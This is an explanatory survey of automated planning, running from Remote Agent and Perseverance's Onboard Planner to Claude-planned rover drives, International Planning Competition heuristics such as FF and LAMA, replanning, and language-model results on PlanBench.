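Deep Space 1 had a 20 MHz processor, and Remote Agent could use at most 45 percent of the processor's time and 32 MB of the spacecraft's memory. The team had written Remote Agent in Lisp, a language popular in AI research, and had to remove the compiler, the debugger and other development tools from the Lisp system to make it fit.

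The first scenario, planned to last two days, began on the morning of Monday 17 May. The planner's search soon took a course the team had never seen in rehearsals, because the spacecraft held a different file of asteroid targets from the test computer and the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Its plan was correct. Remote Agent also dealt with the camera fault, and the ion engine started.

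Around seven the next morning, the engineers realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off on schedule. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, which is called a *deadlock*. The code lacked a safeguard to prevent this if the two parts happened to run in a certain order. According to JPL, the deadlock had not occurred in about 3,000 runs on Earth. The engineers stopped the experiment with about 70 percent of the objectives met.

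Remote Agent did not recover from this failure by itself. Its diagnosis module had a model of the spacecraft but not of Remote Agent's own software. The engineers gathered information by sending simple commands to the executive, and found the cause by late afternoon.

Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. They also wrote a fix for the bug, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to upload it because it had not been tested enough. The second run took place on Friday 21 May with the bug still in the code. In response to simulated faults, Remote Agent revived a failed electronics unit by reactivating it, identified a faulty sensor, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck shut. A real fault also occurred when supporting software failed to confirm a change in the state of the ion engine. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's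 start-up sequence and carried on with the rest of the scenario. The two runs together met all the objectives.

### A planner that ran out of time

Ground tests had already exposed a weakness in the planner. Nayak and colleagues report that the team filed 22 change requests for it in early 1999. In most cases, the planner was working as designed but could not find a plan within the time limit because its search was "thrashing". When it reached a dead end, it undid its most recent choice and tried again, even if a much earlier choice had caused the problem. It had nothing like the clause learning of the SAT solver Grasp.

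Earlier tests had missed the weakness for several reasons. They assumed that the spacecraft could turn within 20 minutes, when some turns took over an hour. The original scenario lasted six days and left gaps between activities. Shortening it to two days removed the gaps and forced the planner to undo many more choices. The automatic tests also covered only pairs of quantities, while some failures depended on three at once, such as the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time until the next pictures.

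It was too late to rewrite the search, so the engineers designed the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful combinations no matter when a replan occurred. They then identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The planner still failed for about 0.5 percent of possible starting times, so the team prepared procedures in case one of those came up. The planner's success in flight was therefore partly due to the engineers' choice of a problem it could solve.

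### The Onboard Planner

NASA kept using onboard planning after 1999, mainly in Earth orbit. *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, a talk by Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), lists more than 12 years of its use on the satellite Earth Observing-1. That satellite used CASPER, a program that could revise a plan while the satellite was carrying it out.

Mars rovers meanwhile followed a *master sequence*, a list that fixed when the rover would wake, heat its motors, carry out each activity and sleep. Planners could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time and energy. If heating finished early, the rover waited. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of the earlier rover Curiosity in which activities used an average of 28 percent fewer resources than predicted.

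People send the Onboard Planner up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a permitted time window, and estimates of the time and energy it needs. They can also make one activity depend on another, for example so that the rover photographs its new surroundings only after it has finished driving. The planner takes the activities in order of priority and schedules each at a time that satisfies all the constraints. It doesn't look ahead to the remaining activities or move one it has already scheduled to make room for another. If an activity doesn't fit, the planner leaves it out. It also decides when the rover should sleep and when to turn on the heaters.

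A second program, the *plan controller*, starts activities early when the rover is ready and delays them when it is not. If a delay becomes too long, the controller cancels the start and the planner looks for another slot. Computing a schedule takes time, so the planner can't add activities that would start within the next few moments. Activities already scheduled to start then are committed, rather like the intentions of a BDI agent.

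Under the master sequence, an arm movement failed if the motors were still too cold at the scheduled time, which happened eight times in the rover's first years. On sol 1250 (a *sol* is a Martian day), near the coldest time of the year, heating part of the arm took almost 30 minutes longer than models or experience suggested. The Onboard Planner waited, and the schedule still had room for the arm work and the drive later that day. This saved two rounds of planning on Earth, according to *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025).

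The planner computes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends unusually early or late, and at regular intervals. In the talk *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) counted 10,688 scheduling cycles over 656 sols, or about 16 a sol. In a later talk with the same title, Chien (2026) gave the same average and reported that the planner had run for over 700 sols by December 2025.

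All these revisions concern when activities happen and whether they fit. According to Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, the team assured scientists that the planner would adjust the times of activities while the scientists kept control of the content. At first the planner couldn't change the order of activities. A later version can reorder them within limits, let drives run longer and add "optional" activities when there is energy to spare. The team never switched on some other functions, including one for preferred times of day, because the benefit did not justify the work of testing them and preparing them for use.

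### What the planner saved

In its first year, the Onboard Planner saved about 10 percent of the output of the rover's nuclear generator, mostly by keeping the computer and heaters off when the rover didn't need them. The rover used only about half of this energy. People on Earth still planned cautiously, so the battery was often nearly full and the rover had to discard the surplus. Verma and colleagues point out that the lost energy was more than twice what Perseverance used for all its driving in the same period. They also estimate that earlier starts and later finishes added nearly 800 metres of driving.

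The planner was most useful after failures. Sample collection stopped with a fault on sols 942 and 947. Both times, the planner cancelled everything that depended on the sample and shut the rover down, saving about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's capacity. The next plan had enough energy for a third attempt, which succeeded, and for a drive of more than 300 metres. The planner did not diagnose the faults. Engineers found that protection for position sensors had stopped both attempts, and later relaxed its settings.

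In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities went ahead, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities people had directly scheduled. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. That figure depends on a guess about what the rover would have achieved under the old system, which Verma and colleagues consider nearly impossible to project accurately because one failed activity can alter the plans for days. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports a significant reduction in idle time, for which the evidence is more direct.

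| | Remote Agent | Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 20 MHz, up to 45% available | 133 MHz, shared with other software |
| Goals | People supply them; the planner can reject some | People supply them; the planner can leave some out |
| Search | Undoes choices at dead ends | Never undoes a choice |
| Finding the cause of a fault | A module with a model of the spacecraft | Mostly engineers on Earth |
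| Time in control | About 35 hours | Over 700 sols by December 2025 |

The newer system is less ambitious than Remote Agent in that it searches less and does not infer which component has failed. Moffi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an optimal planner and say its designers targeted the largest sources of waste and accepted the rest.

The simpler search has an advantage, because a planner that never undoes a choice cannot thrash. According to Chien, JPL proved that the planner always finishes and calculated that its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of activities. Remote Agent's team had no such guarantee. The Onboard Planner's achievement is that it works on Mars every day. Its way of forming and correcting plans is hardly a conceptual advance, and a competent programmer in 1999 could have built the planner from a description.

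### AutoNav and AEGIS

During a scheduled drive, another program, AutoNav, chooses the path. It takes pairs of pictures, builds a map of the ground ahead and steers around hazards on the way to a point that people have set. Mars Daily reports that it assesses the terrain separately for each wheel and compares routes, whereas earlier rovers could adjust only over shorter distances. The rover also compares successive pictures to measure how far it has actually moved, since its wheels may slip in sand. AutoNav can therefore keep correcting its path without waiting for instructions from Earth.

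Some of this improvement came from hardware. Perseverance has a second processor with a specialised chip that handles images in milliseconds, so the rover can analyse the ground while it moves, and avoiding hazards does not slow it down. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports average speeds of about 93 metres an hour with full hazard avoidance and 82 metres an hour on paths followed without using the rover's map. On 19 June 2025, the rover drove a record 411.7 metres in one sol, all but about 9 of them with full hazard avoidance.

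The same paper puts the share of autonomous driving at over 90 percent, while its table gives only 75.28 percent for full hazard avoidance. The earlier paper by Verma and colleagues accounts for the difference, because it counts three kinds of driving as autonomous. Up to September 2024, the rover had covered 75.08 percent of its distance with full hazard avoidance and 0.61 percent in a mode that stops at a hazard but doesn't go round it. On another 15.31 percent, it mapped the ground but followed the path sent from Earth without using the map to check whether the path was safe. These add up to 91 percent. The 75 percent figure is the better measure of how much of the path the rover chose itself.

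AutoNav can change its path but not the rules people gave it. Its initial limit on the tilt of the ground was a cautious 16 degrees. That worked on the crater floor, but in March 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground where AutoNav could find no acceptable path. For two months people planned the drives, which averaged 43 metres instead of AutoNav's usual 130. A team at JPL then revised the limits and parts of the program, and Perseverance could later drive itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees.

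AEGIS comes closer to choosing a goal. According to Moffi and colleagues, the Mars Exploration Rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance have all used it. It finds rocks in a picture, measures properties such as size and brightness, ranks the rocks by criteria that scientists have set, and points an instrument at the highest-ranked one. The scientists may not have seen that rock before the rover examines it, but people have already decided that the rover should examine rocks and what makes a rock interesting. AEGIS has about as much freedom as Brooks's robot Allen had, but it chooses among objects that are harder to recognise, so its main advance is in perception.

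### Two drives planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. JPL's engineers had asked Claude to choose *waypoints*, the fixed points along a route at which the rover takes up new instructions. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers had done this job on every earlier mission, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

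Claude received pictures from an orbiting camera and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path among them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers also gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL's engineers had developed for an earlier rover mission.

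The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. According to Anthropic, they made only minor changes. For example, pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the drivers also set the opening stretch on 10 December. People therefore contributed to the planning, although JPL describes the routes as made without the input of human route planners.

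The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. The mission team set the goal, and Claude criticised and revised its plan before the rover carried it out. Claude took no part once the rover was moving. A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to arrive, so a model on Earth could not have steered the rover around a rock in time. The rover's own software made the corrections during the drive, and it could choose paths only inside zones marked out in advance.

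A route-finding program from the 1990s could have joined up the waypoints if someone had given it a map with every hazard marked. The difficult part was judging from an orbital image which ground the rover should avoid. Nobody wrote a domain model of Martian terrain for Claude. It combined its general training with the material from JPL, then expressed the result in a specialised command language. General training gave it a source of planning knowledge that no designer had in 1999, but people still had to collect and supply much of the knowledge about this particular rover.

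Two successful drives are little evidence of reliability, especially since engineers checked both routes first. Neither JPL nor Anthropic compares Claude's routes with ones that people drew for the same ground. The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. As of early December 2026, neither organisation appears to have announced another drive planned by Claude.

### Why it took 24 years

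Remote Agent showed in 1999 that a spacecraft could make and revise its own plans, and Earth Observing-1 later did so for years. Slow processors explain only part of the delay in bringing this to Mars, because the Onboard Planner needs little computation. Much of the rest came from the work of making sure that a new program would not endanger the spacecraft.

Remote Agent's engineers had run into this problem. They fixed over 800 bugs in six months, but as the flight approached, they began to leave bugs in place because any fix could introduce new errors and there was no time to retest the whole system. A review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes. The deadlock then showed that a serious fault could survive thousands of test runs. Deep Space 1 was meant for testing risky technology, whereas Perseverance is a unique machine worth billions of dollars.

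A rover is also harder to schedule because it has to heat its motors before using them, sleep to save energy and be awake for many of its activities. The master sequence wasted time, but it worked, and engineers could read it and know what the rover would do next. Perseverance needed to get more done each sol than Curiosity had, which finally gave JPL a strong reason to change.

Eight years passed between the approval of the change in August 2015 and its first routine use. JPL had hoped to start 90 days after landing. Moffi and colleagues report that the project paused in April 2020, ten months before the landing, and did not resume until May 2022. Parjan and Gaines report that engineers found and resolved 57 anomalies in tests against 154 requirements. More than 150 members of the mission team took a training course. In mid-2023, the planner controlled the rover for half an hour, using dummy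 activities that moved nothing. It later controlled the rover for a whole sol of real work.

This caution seems to have worked. By early 2025, Waldram counted 25 reports of problems connected with the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission. None made the team return to the old method, though the team did use it temporarily when the Sun blocked communication and during a software update.

Other new software for the rover has faced similar delays. One program works out the rover's position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit, which would allow much longer drives. JPL demonstrated it on Mars in July 2023 but did not run the complete procedure until February 2026. In between, engineers had to update tools on Earth, work around faulty memory in the processor that runs the program, and wait for a test rover whose wheel motors another team had borrowed.

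The drives planned by Claude avoided most of this. The model ran on Earth and wrote commands in the rover's existing language. Engineers could check each route in their usual simulator before sending it and did not have to install or certify new software on the rover.

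## Planning programs in the international competitions since 1998

The International Planning Competition tests programs on hard searches, which the planner JPL gave Perseverance avoids. Since 1998, its organisers have given all entrants the same problem files and measured what each program solves within fixed limits on time and memory. The files describe each problem completely and correctly, including the goal, so the competition tests almost nothing but plan formation, although some researchers also study planning with more goals than one plan can meet.

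For the first contest, Drew McDermott and the organising committee created the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), which became the standard notation for planning problems. One PDDL file lists the actions of a domain, with preconditions and effects much like those of STRIPS. Another gives the objects, starting state and goal of a particular problem. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (Howe and Dahlman, 2002) reports that five planners received 170 problems in one track and 165 in another. These came from seven domains, one of which no developer had seen. *The Seventh International Planning Competition* (García-Olaya, Jiménez and Linares López, 2011) counts 55 planners in the seventh contest, some of them versions of the same program.

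### Graphplan and planning as satisfiability

Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor between the mail room and room 214. Parcels A and B are in the mail room and need to go to room 214, and the robot has a tray that can hold both.

Four of the five planners of 1998 built on Graphplan, which Blum and Furst (1997) presented in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis*. Graphplan builds alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer contains the facts that hold at the start, the second the actions that are possible then, and the third every fact that might hold one step later. If a robot could move to either the mail room or room 214 in that step, both locations appear in the third layer, but Graphplan marks them as mutually exclusive because the robot can't make both moves at once. It adds layers until all the goals appear and no two of them exclude each other, then searches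 backwards for actions that achieve them. If it finds none, it adds another layer. The marks rule out many hopeless combinations before the search begins. Graphplan returns a plan with the fewest possible time steps or reports that no plan exists, and it outperformed the established planners Prodigy and UCPOP.

One of the 1998 entrants, BlackBox, translates planning problems into formulas for a SAT solver. As Torralba and Croitoru explain in *Planning Systems and the IPC*, it starts with plans of length zero and adds one step at a time until the solver finds a solution. Because a better SAT solver makes such a planner faster, BlackBox's inventors, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, predicted in 1999 that research on planning methods would become superfluous. SAT solvers did improve greatly, as Fichte and colleagues showed, but most of the planners that won later competitions used other methods.

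### Ignoring the delete lists

HSP, another entrant in 1998, searches forward from the starting state. It decides which state to try next using a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. A route-finding program can use straight-line distance, but a planner that has to handle any domain must compute its estimate from the PDDL files alone.

Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's HSP did this by considering an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. This problem is called the *delete relaxation* because it ignores the actions' delete lists. In it, a robot that drives from the corridor to the mail room ends up in both places.

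In the parcel problem, the robot can move between neighbouring rooms, load a parcel that is in the same room, and unload a parcel from its tray. The shortest real plan has seven actions: move to the mail room, load A, load B, move to the corridor, move to room 214, unload A and unload B. Without delete lists, the useful actions and facts appear in this order:

| Step | Useful actions | New facts |
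|---|---|---|
| Start | | Robot in corridor; A and B in mail room |
| 1 | Move to mail room; move to room 214 | Robot in mail room; robot in room 214 |
| 2 | Load A; load B | A on tray; B on tray |
| 3 | Unload A in 214; unload B in 214 | A in room 214; B in room 214 |

The relaxed plan has six actions, so the estimate is 6. This is one less than the true distance because the robot in the relaxed problem never has to return to the corridor.

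HSP's own estimate for this problem would be 8 actions. It estimates how many actions each fact requires and adds the numbers as if the facts were independent. Getting the robot to the mail room takes 1 action, and so does getting it to room 214. Getting parcel A onto the tray takes 2, a move and a load. Getting parcel A into room 214 takes 4: 2 to put it on the tray, 1 to move the robot to the room and 1 to unload. Parcel B adds another 4, although the same two moves serve both parcels.

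The planner FF (Fast-Forward), which entered the competition in 2000, avoids this double counting by computing an actual relaxed plan. In *The FF Planning System*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) find this plan by running Graphplan on the relaxed problem. Without delete lists there are no mutual exclusions, so Graphplan never has to undo a choice and finishes in polynomial time. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so FF uses any relaxed plan that Graphplan finds.

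From the corridor, both of the robot's possible moves lead to states with an estimate of 6, the same as at the start. FF therefore looks two steps ahead and finds a state with an estimate of 5, in which the robot is in the mail room with one parcel loaded. It commits to reaching that state and searches again from there. Loading the other parcel lowers the estimate to 4, and each remaining action of the real plan lowers it by one. If this method reaches a dead end, FF starts again with a more thorough search.

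FF also saves time by considering only *helpful actions*, roughly those that could begin a relaxed plan. On one task of scheduling jobs on machines, the 637 states FF examined had 523,030 successors, of which only 7,663 came from helpful actions.

FF worked well on the computers of 2000. In that year's competition, the organisers gave each planner up to half an hour per task on a 500 MHz Pentium III, and FF did better overall than every other fully automatic entrant. It solved one task with 50 blocks in 1.27 seconds, while a rival called System R needed almost 15 minutes, but System R solved all the blocks tasks and FF only about two thirds. Hoffmann and Nebel also compared FF with a later version of IPP, a planner from the 1998 competition, on a 350 MHz machine. In a domain about moving objects in a briefcase, IPP failed on every task with seven or more objects, while FF solved tasks with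 eleven in under a second. Because both programs ran on the same computer, faster hardware can't explain the difference. By 2004, according to Hoffmann's *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2005), twelve of the thirteen competing planners that did not aim for optimal plans used heuristics based on relaxed plans.

These successes depended partly on the kind of problems tested. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledge that they designed FF by watching it work on standard examples, and that in almost all of those domains a plan, though not the best one, can in principle be found in polynomial time. Planning in general is much harder. FF exploits a simple structure that many practical problems may share, but its results don't show how well it would work on problems without that structure.

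### Landmarks, novelty and portfolios

Parcel A is on the tray at some point in every solution to the parcel problem. A fact that must be true at some point in every solution is called a *landmark*. In *The LAMA Planner*, Richter and Westphal (2010) describe LAMA, a program that finds landmarks before it starts searching and then estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks it has yet to reach. A landmark can also be a set of alternatives. If the robot had two trays, A could go on either, so the landmark would be "A is on tray 1 or tray 2". Deciding whether a fact is a landmark can be as hard as planning, so LAMA looks only for landmarks it can find quickly.

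LAMA uses this count alongside FF's estimate. It keeps a separate queue of states for each and takes states from the two queues in turn, so it can still make progress when one estimate is misleading. LAMA won in 2008 by a wide margin, which surprised its developers because landmarks had brought only a moderate improvement in their earlier tests. They later found that landmarks had mainly made up for a mistake in how they had changed FF's estimate. Because the contest rewarded plans with a low total cost, they had built the costs of actions into the estimate, and this made it considerably worse at guiding the search to any plan at all.

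Heuristics can trap a search among states that all look equally promising. In 2012, Nir Lipovetzky and Geffner proposed that planners favour states that contain something new. The *novelty* of a state is the size of the smallest set of facts in it that have not occurred together in any earlier state of the search. When the robot first enters the mail room, one fact is new, so the novelty is 1. When it first returns to the corridor with parcel A, earlier states have included the robot in the corridor and A on the tray, but never both together, so the novelty is 2. Planners rarely check sets of more than two facts because there are too many.

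A planner that combined novelty with heuristics won the 2018 track for speed. Corrêa and Seipp (2024), in *Consolidating LAMA with Best-First Width Search*, added the same method to LAMA and tested the result on 2,426 competition tasks. LAMA alone solved 2,081 and the novelty planner 2,042, but the combination solved only 2,029. After they removed parts of both programs, the combination solved 2,120. Its speed score was then 13 percent higher than that of the best recent competitor they tested, but only 1 percent higher than LAMA's.

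Many recent winners are *portfolios*, which divide the available time among several planners or choose one to suit the problem. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, report that entrants described 25 of the 65 programs in the classical tracks as portfolios. Critics object that a portfolio can win mainly because of a component someone else wrote, and that its success is harder to learn from. The organisers accepted portfolios because they could find no clean definition of one. LAMA, for example, runs several searches and heuristics, yet few people call it a portfolio.

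In 2023, the organisers ran the 2011 version of LAMA for comparison. It scored 40.28 for speed, just ahead of the official winner, DecStar, with 40.25. Only three entrants beat LAMA in the plan-quality track, and two of them, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, shared first place. Both are portfolios that include novelty-based search. Levitron adds a planner that works directly with general action descriptions instead of first listing every combination of objects.

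The track for provably optimal plans had an even simpler baseline, a blind search that used no estimates. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) lists 77 solved tasks for the winning portfolio, Ragnarok, and 50 for the blind search. Half of the 22 entrants had trouble with the Rubik's Cube tasks, which needed a PDDL feature that those entrants supported poorly. Even without those tasks, the blind search did better than eleven entrants. All seven domains were new that year, and elaborate estimates may take more time than they save when nobody has tuned them for the problems.

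### Old and new planners on one machine

LAMA's performance in 2023 led a group at Linköping University to ask whether this kind of planning had made any conceptual progress in recent decades. For *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) collected 29 planners from the competitions of 1998 to 2023, repaired old code where necessary and ran them all on the same modern processors. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task. The tasks came from 42 domains, and the researchers used versions large enough to challenge modern planners, which find many of the original problems too easy. The table gives each planner that set a new record:

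| Year | Planner | Main method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | Satisfiability | 42 |
| 2000 | FF | Relaxed plans | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | Landmarks and relaxed plans | 644 |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | The same, with a different series of searches | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | Ignores only some of the deletions | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | Portfolio | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | Portfolio | 953 |

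The record rose by 911 tasks in 25 years. Planners up to 2011 added 739 of these (81 percent), including 495 from FF, and later planners added 172. Lequen and colleagues reasonably call progress since 2008 steady, but most of the total gain came before then. Excluding portfolios, the best planner after 2011 is Mercury, which solved only 38 more tasks than LAMA.

The count has some biases. The tasks were so large that the planners of 1998 solved hardly any, and FF's lead would probably be smaller on easier ones. The last few tasks in a domain may also be far harder than the first few, so the gain of 172 tasks since 2011 may understate the progress. No planner from 2002 to 2006 beat FF, but the researchers could not obtain the code of every early planner. They also left out the SGPlan family, which had placed first in 2006, after finding that its 2008 entry contained domain-specific knowledge,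 which the rules forbade.

The museum ran no planners on old computers, so it provides only half of a hardware swap. Among SAT solvers, new methods had a larger advantage on the newer machine, and the same may be true of planners. For FF, at least, the 2000 competition and the briefcase tests provide the missing results from old computers.

Comparing HSP with FF is especially useful for judging what a designer in 1999 lacked. Both planners search forward and ignore delete lists, an idea that Bonet and Geffner had published by 1997, yet HSP solved 37 of the museum's tasks and FF solved 537. FF's relaxed plans, helpful actions and search method are new algorithms, and so conceptual advances by a broad definition, but they refine an idea that any well-read designer already knew. Landmarks and novelty came later and are more distinct ideas, although their measured gains are smaller. Some old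 methods are still the best on particular domains. System R, for example, solved all 30 tasks in the 2008 domain Scanalyzer, while almost no other planner solved more than 20.

SAT-based planning did not fulfil its inventors' prediction. Madagascar, a 2014 planner with a SAT solver adapted to planning, solved 380 of the museum's tasks, fewer than FF. Large language models, developed outside the planning field, are a more recent challenge to heuristic search. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 is competitive with LAMA on standard PDDL domains.

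Like STRIPS, all the planners in these competitions still depend on people to describe each domain. In 2002, the competition had a separate category for planners that were also given hand-written advice on solving the problems. Long and Fox (2003) report in *The 3rd International Planning Competition* that the best automatic planner, LPG, solved 372 of the 428 problems it attempted. TLPlan, which used such advice, solved every problem it attempted. Botea, Kishimoto and colleagues at IBM (2019) judged in *When AI Plans Ahead* that the science of solving well-formulated planning problems was ahead of the science of formulating them, which still relied heavily on human experts.

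### When the plan fails

A classical planner stops once it has produced a plan. If a delivery robot carrying out the plan then finds a door locked, someone has to decide whether to repair the plan or compute a new one. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, changing an old plan to fit a new situation is as hard as planning from nothing, even though most of the old plan may still be good. Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be even harder, because the planner must then find a plan close to the old one rather than any plan that works.

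Worst-case results are a poor guide to ordinary cases. In 2006, Maria Fox, Alfonso Gerevini, Derek Long and Ivan Serina compared plan repair with replanning in experiments, using a version of LPG that could start from an existing plan. They measured *plan stability* by counting the actions that appeared in only the old plan or only the new one. Repair changed less of the plan than replanning did, and could also be faster. Stability matters when other people rely on the plan. If a nurse is waiting at a lift for a delivery, a new route that is two steps shorter may be worse than the old one with a small detour.

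In 2004 the competition added a track in which actions had uncertain outcomes, and a planner that replanned from scratch nevertheless won it. Such problems are Markov decision processes, for which a planner could in principle compute a policy that covers every outcome. The winner, FF-Replan, by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, instead removed the probabilities from the problem, used FF to find a plan and followed it until something unexpected happened. It then called FF again from the new state.

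A planner can remove the probabilities in two simple ways. One keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other turns each possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner acts as if it could choose whether a door will be locked. *SAP Speaks PDDL*, by Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft (2012), uses the second method to compute heuristics for planning business processes.

FF-Replan works much like the strategy that the SRI researchers considered for Shakey in 1972 and rejected because it took too much computation, except that it replans only after an unexpected outcome. Replanning had become practical because computers were faster and because FF could solve in a second problems that earlier planners could not solve at all. A better method of forming plans thus gave designers a workable way to correct them, without any new idea about correction.

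Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux replied in 2007 that the competition's problems were too easy to show the value of reasoning about probabilities. In most of them, a planner could recover from bad luck by trying again. Replanning fails when a mistake is permanent. Suppose a car may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road, and the short route to its destination has no spare tyres along the way, while a longer one does. A planner that ignores the chance of a flat tyre takes the short route, and once the car is stranded, replanning can't help. On large problems of this type, FF-Replan almost always fails, while a planner that takes the probabilities into account can reach the goal every time. The 2004 result therefore shows that replanning is enough where errors are easy to undo, as they are in many office deliveries but not for a rover on a steep slope.

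### Planning without acting

In a position paper, *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) argued that researchers had built many planners but very few "actors", complete systems that carry out tasks and keep reasoning as they do so. They praised the progress in search, but thought that search was no longer the bottleneck and that the neglect of acting was a main reason why few organisations used automated planning.

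One example is a system for managing the port of Bremen, which handles millions of cars a year. The overall plan for each car is to unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. Finding these six steps doesn't require a planner, but carrying them out is difficult because ships may arrive unexpectedly, cars may get damaged and storage areas may become unavailable. "Store", for instance, involves separate procedures for the gate, the truck and the storage area, which have to exchange messages and may reject each other's requests. The system must work out these details during the operation, when it has the necessary information, and revise them when circumstances change.

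Ghallab and colleagues also explain that researchers preferred planning because it is easy to define as a mathematical problem with an input and an output, whereas the boundary between acting and executing commands is blurred. Competitions probably strengthened this preference, since organisers can score a finished plan automatically. The planner on the Perseverance rover supports the criticism, because it searches less than Remote Agent's did and has been most useful when activities failed or took an unexpected amount of time.

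The three researchers followed the paper with a textbook, *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016), which describes a program called the Refinement Acting Engine. For each task, people write several methods, which are small programs with loops and conditions. The engine chooses one that suits the situation and tries another if it fails. Georgeff and Lansky's PRS of 1987 inspired the engine, which closely resembles it. Sunandita Patra and colleagues, including the same three researchers, later added a planner that simulates the methods many times before the engine commits to one. In simulated tests published in 2021, the engine succeeded more often and worked more efficiently with this planner than without it. The planner uses the same methods that the engine runs, whereas classical planners look ahead using simplified descriptions of actions, and PRS chose among its procedures without simulating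 them first.

Other researchers have connected existing planners to robots. ROSPlan, released in 2015, links PDDL planners to the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software. It sends the planned actions to the robot and can request a new plan when an action fails. The *First Call for Papers* for the 2026 meeting of ICAPS, the main planning conference, lists execution, monitoring, failure diagnosis and model repair among its topics.

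The International Planning Competition had five tracks in 2023, and only the probabilistic track dealt with actions with uncertain outcomes. That track received 4 of the 92 entries.

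## Language models on formal planning problems

Unlike the planners in the competitions, a language model has no hand-written search procedure, because its developers train it to predict text. When researchers first gave language models planning problems, in 2022 and 2023, the models failed at tasks that a classical planner finishes in a fraction of a second.

### PlanBench and the early failures

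A language model that lists the steps for making tea may have worked them out or recalled them from similar lists it has read. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) designed *PlanBench* to distinguish planning from recall, using the kinds of problem found in the planning competitions. A program generates each problem, turns it into English and passes the model's answer to a *validator*, which carries out the plan step by step and checks that every precondition and the goal are met. The roughly 26,250 prompts come from the Logistics domain, which is about deliveries, and the Blocksworld domain, in which a hand builds stacks by moving one block at a time. Besides writing plans, the models had to predict a plan's effects, reuse parts of an old plan and replan after an unexpected change.

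In one sample problem, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions. GPT-4 gave a valid plan with six, because it first took the red block off the blue one unnecessarily.

In tests that the same group published in 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. The researchers then replaced the names of actions and relations with misleading words in one version and with random strings in another, and GPT-4's success rate fell below 5 percent. Renaming leaves the structure of a problem unchanged, so a classical planner does exactly as well as before.

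Subbarao Kambhampati, who led the group at Arizona State University, explained such results as *approximate retrieval*, meaning that the models recombined pieces of text that resembled the question and failed when its wording resembled nothing in their training data. He thought models could usefully suggest plans for another program to check, but could not be trusted to plan alone. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), earlier studies also found that models struggled to correct their own plans and that writing out their reasoning helped only a little.

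In September 2024 the group tested o1, a family of models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 41.6 percent of 600 Blocksworld problems with misleading names after seeing one worked example. With random names and no example, it solved 37.3 percent. Earlier models had solved almost none of these problems. Fast Downward, the planning system on which LAMA is built, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview averaged 82 seconds on the first test and 111 on the second.

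### 360 new problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the current version of the study that found GPT-5 competitive with LAMA. It now includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, to reduce the risk that the problems had appeared in a model's training data. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench.

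Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a planner or write a program. A validator checked the answers. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

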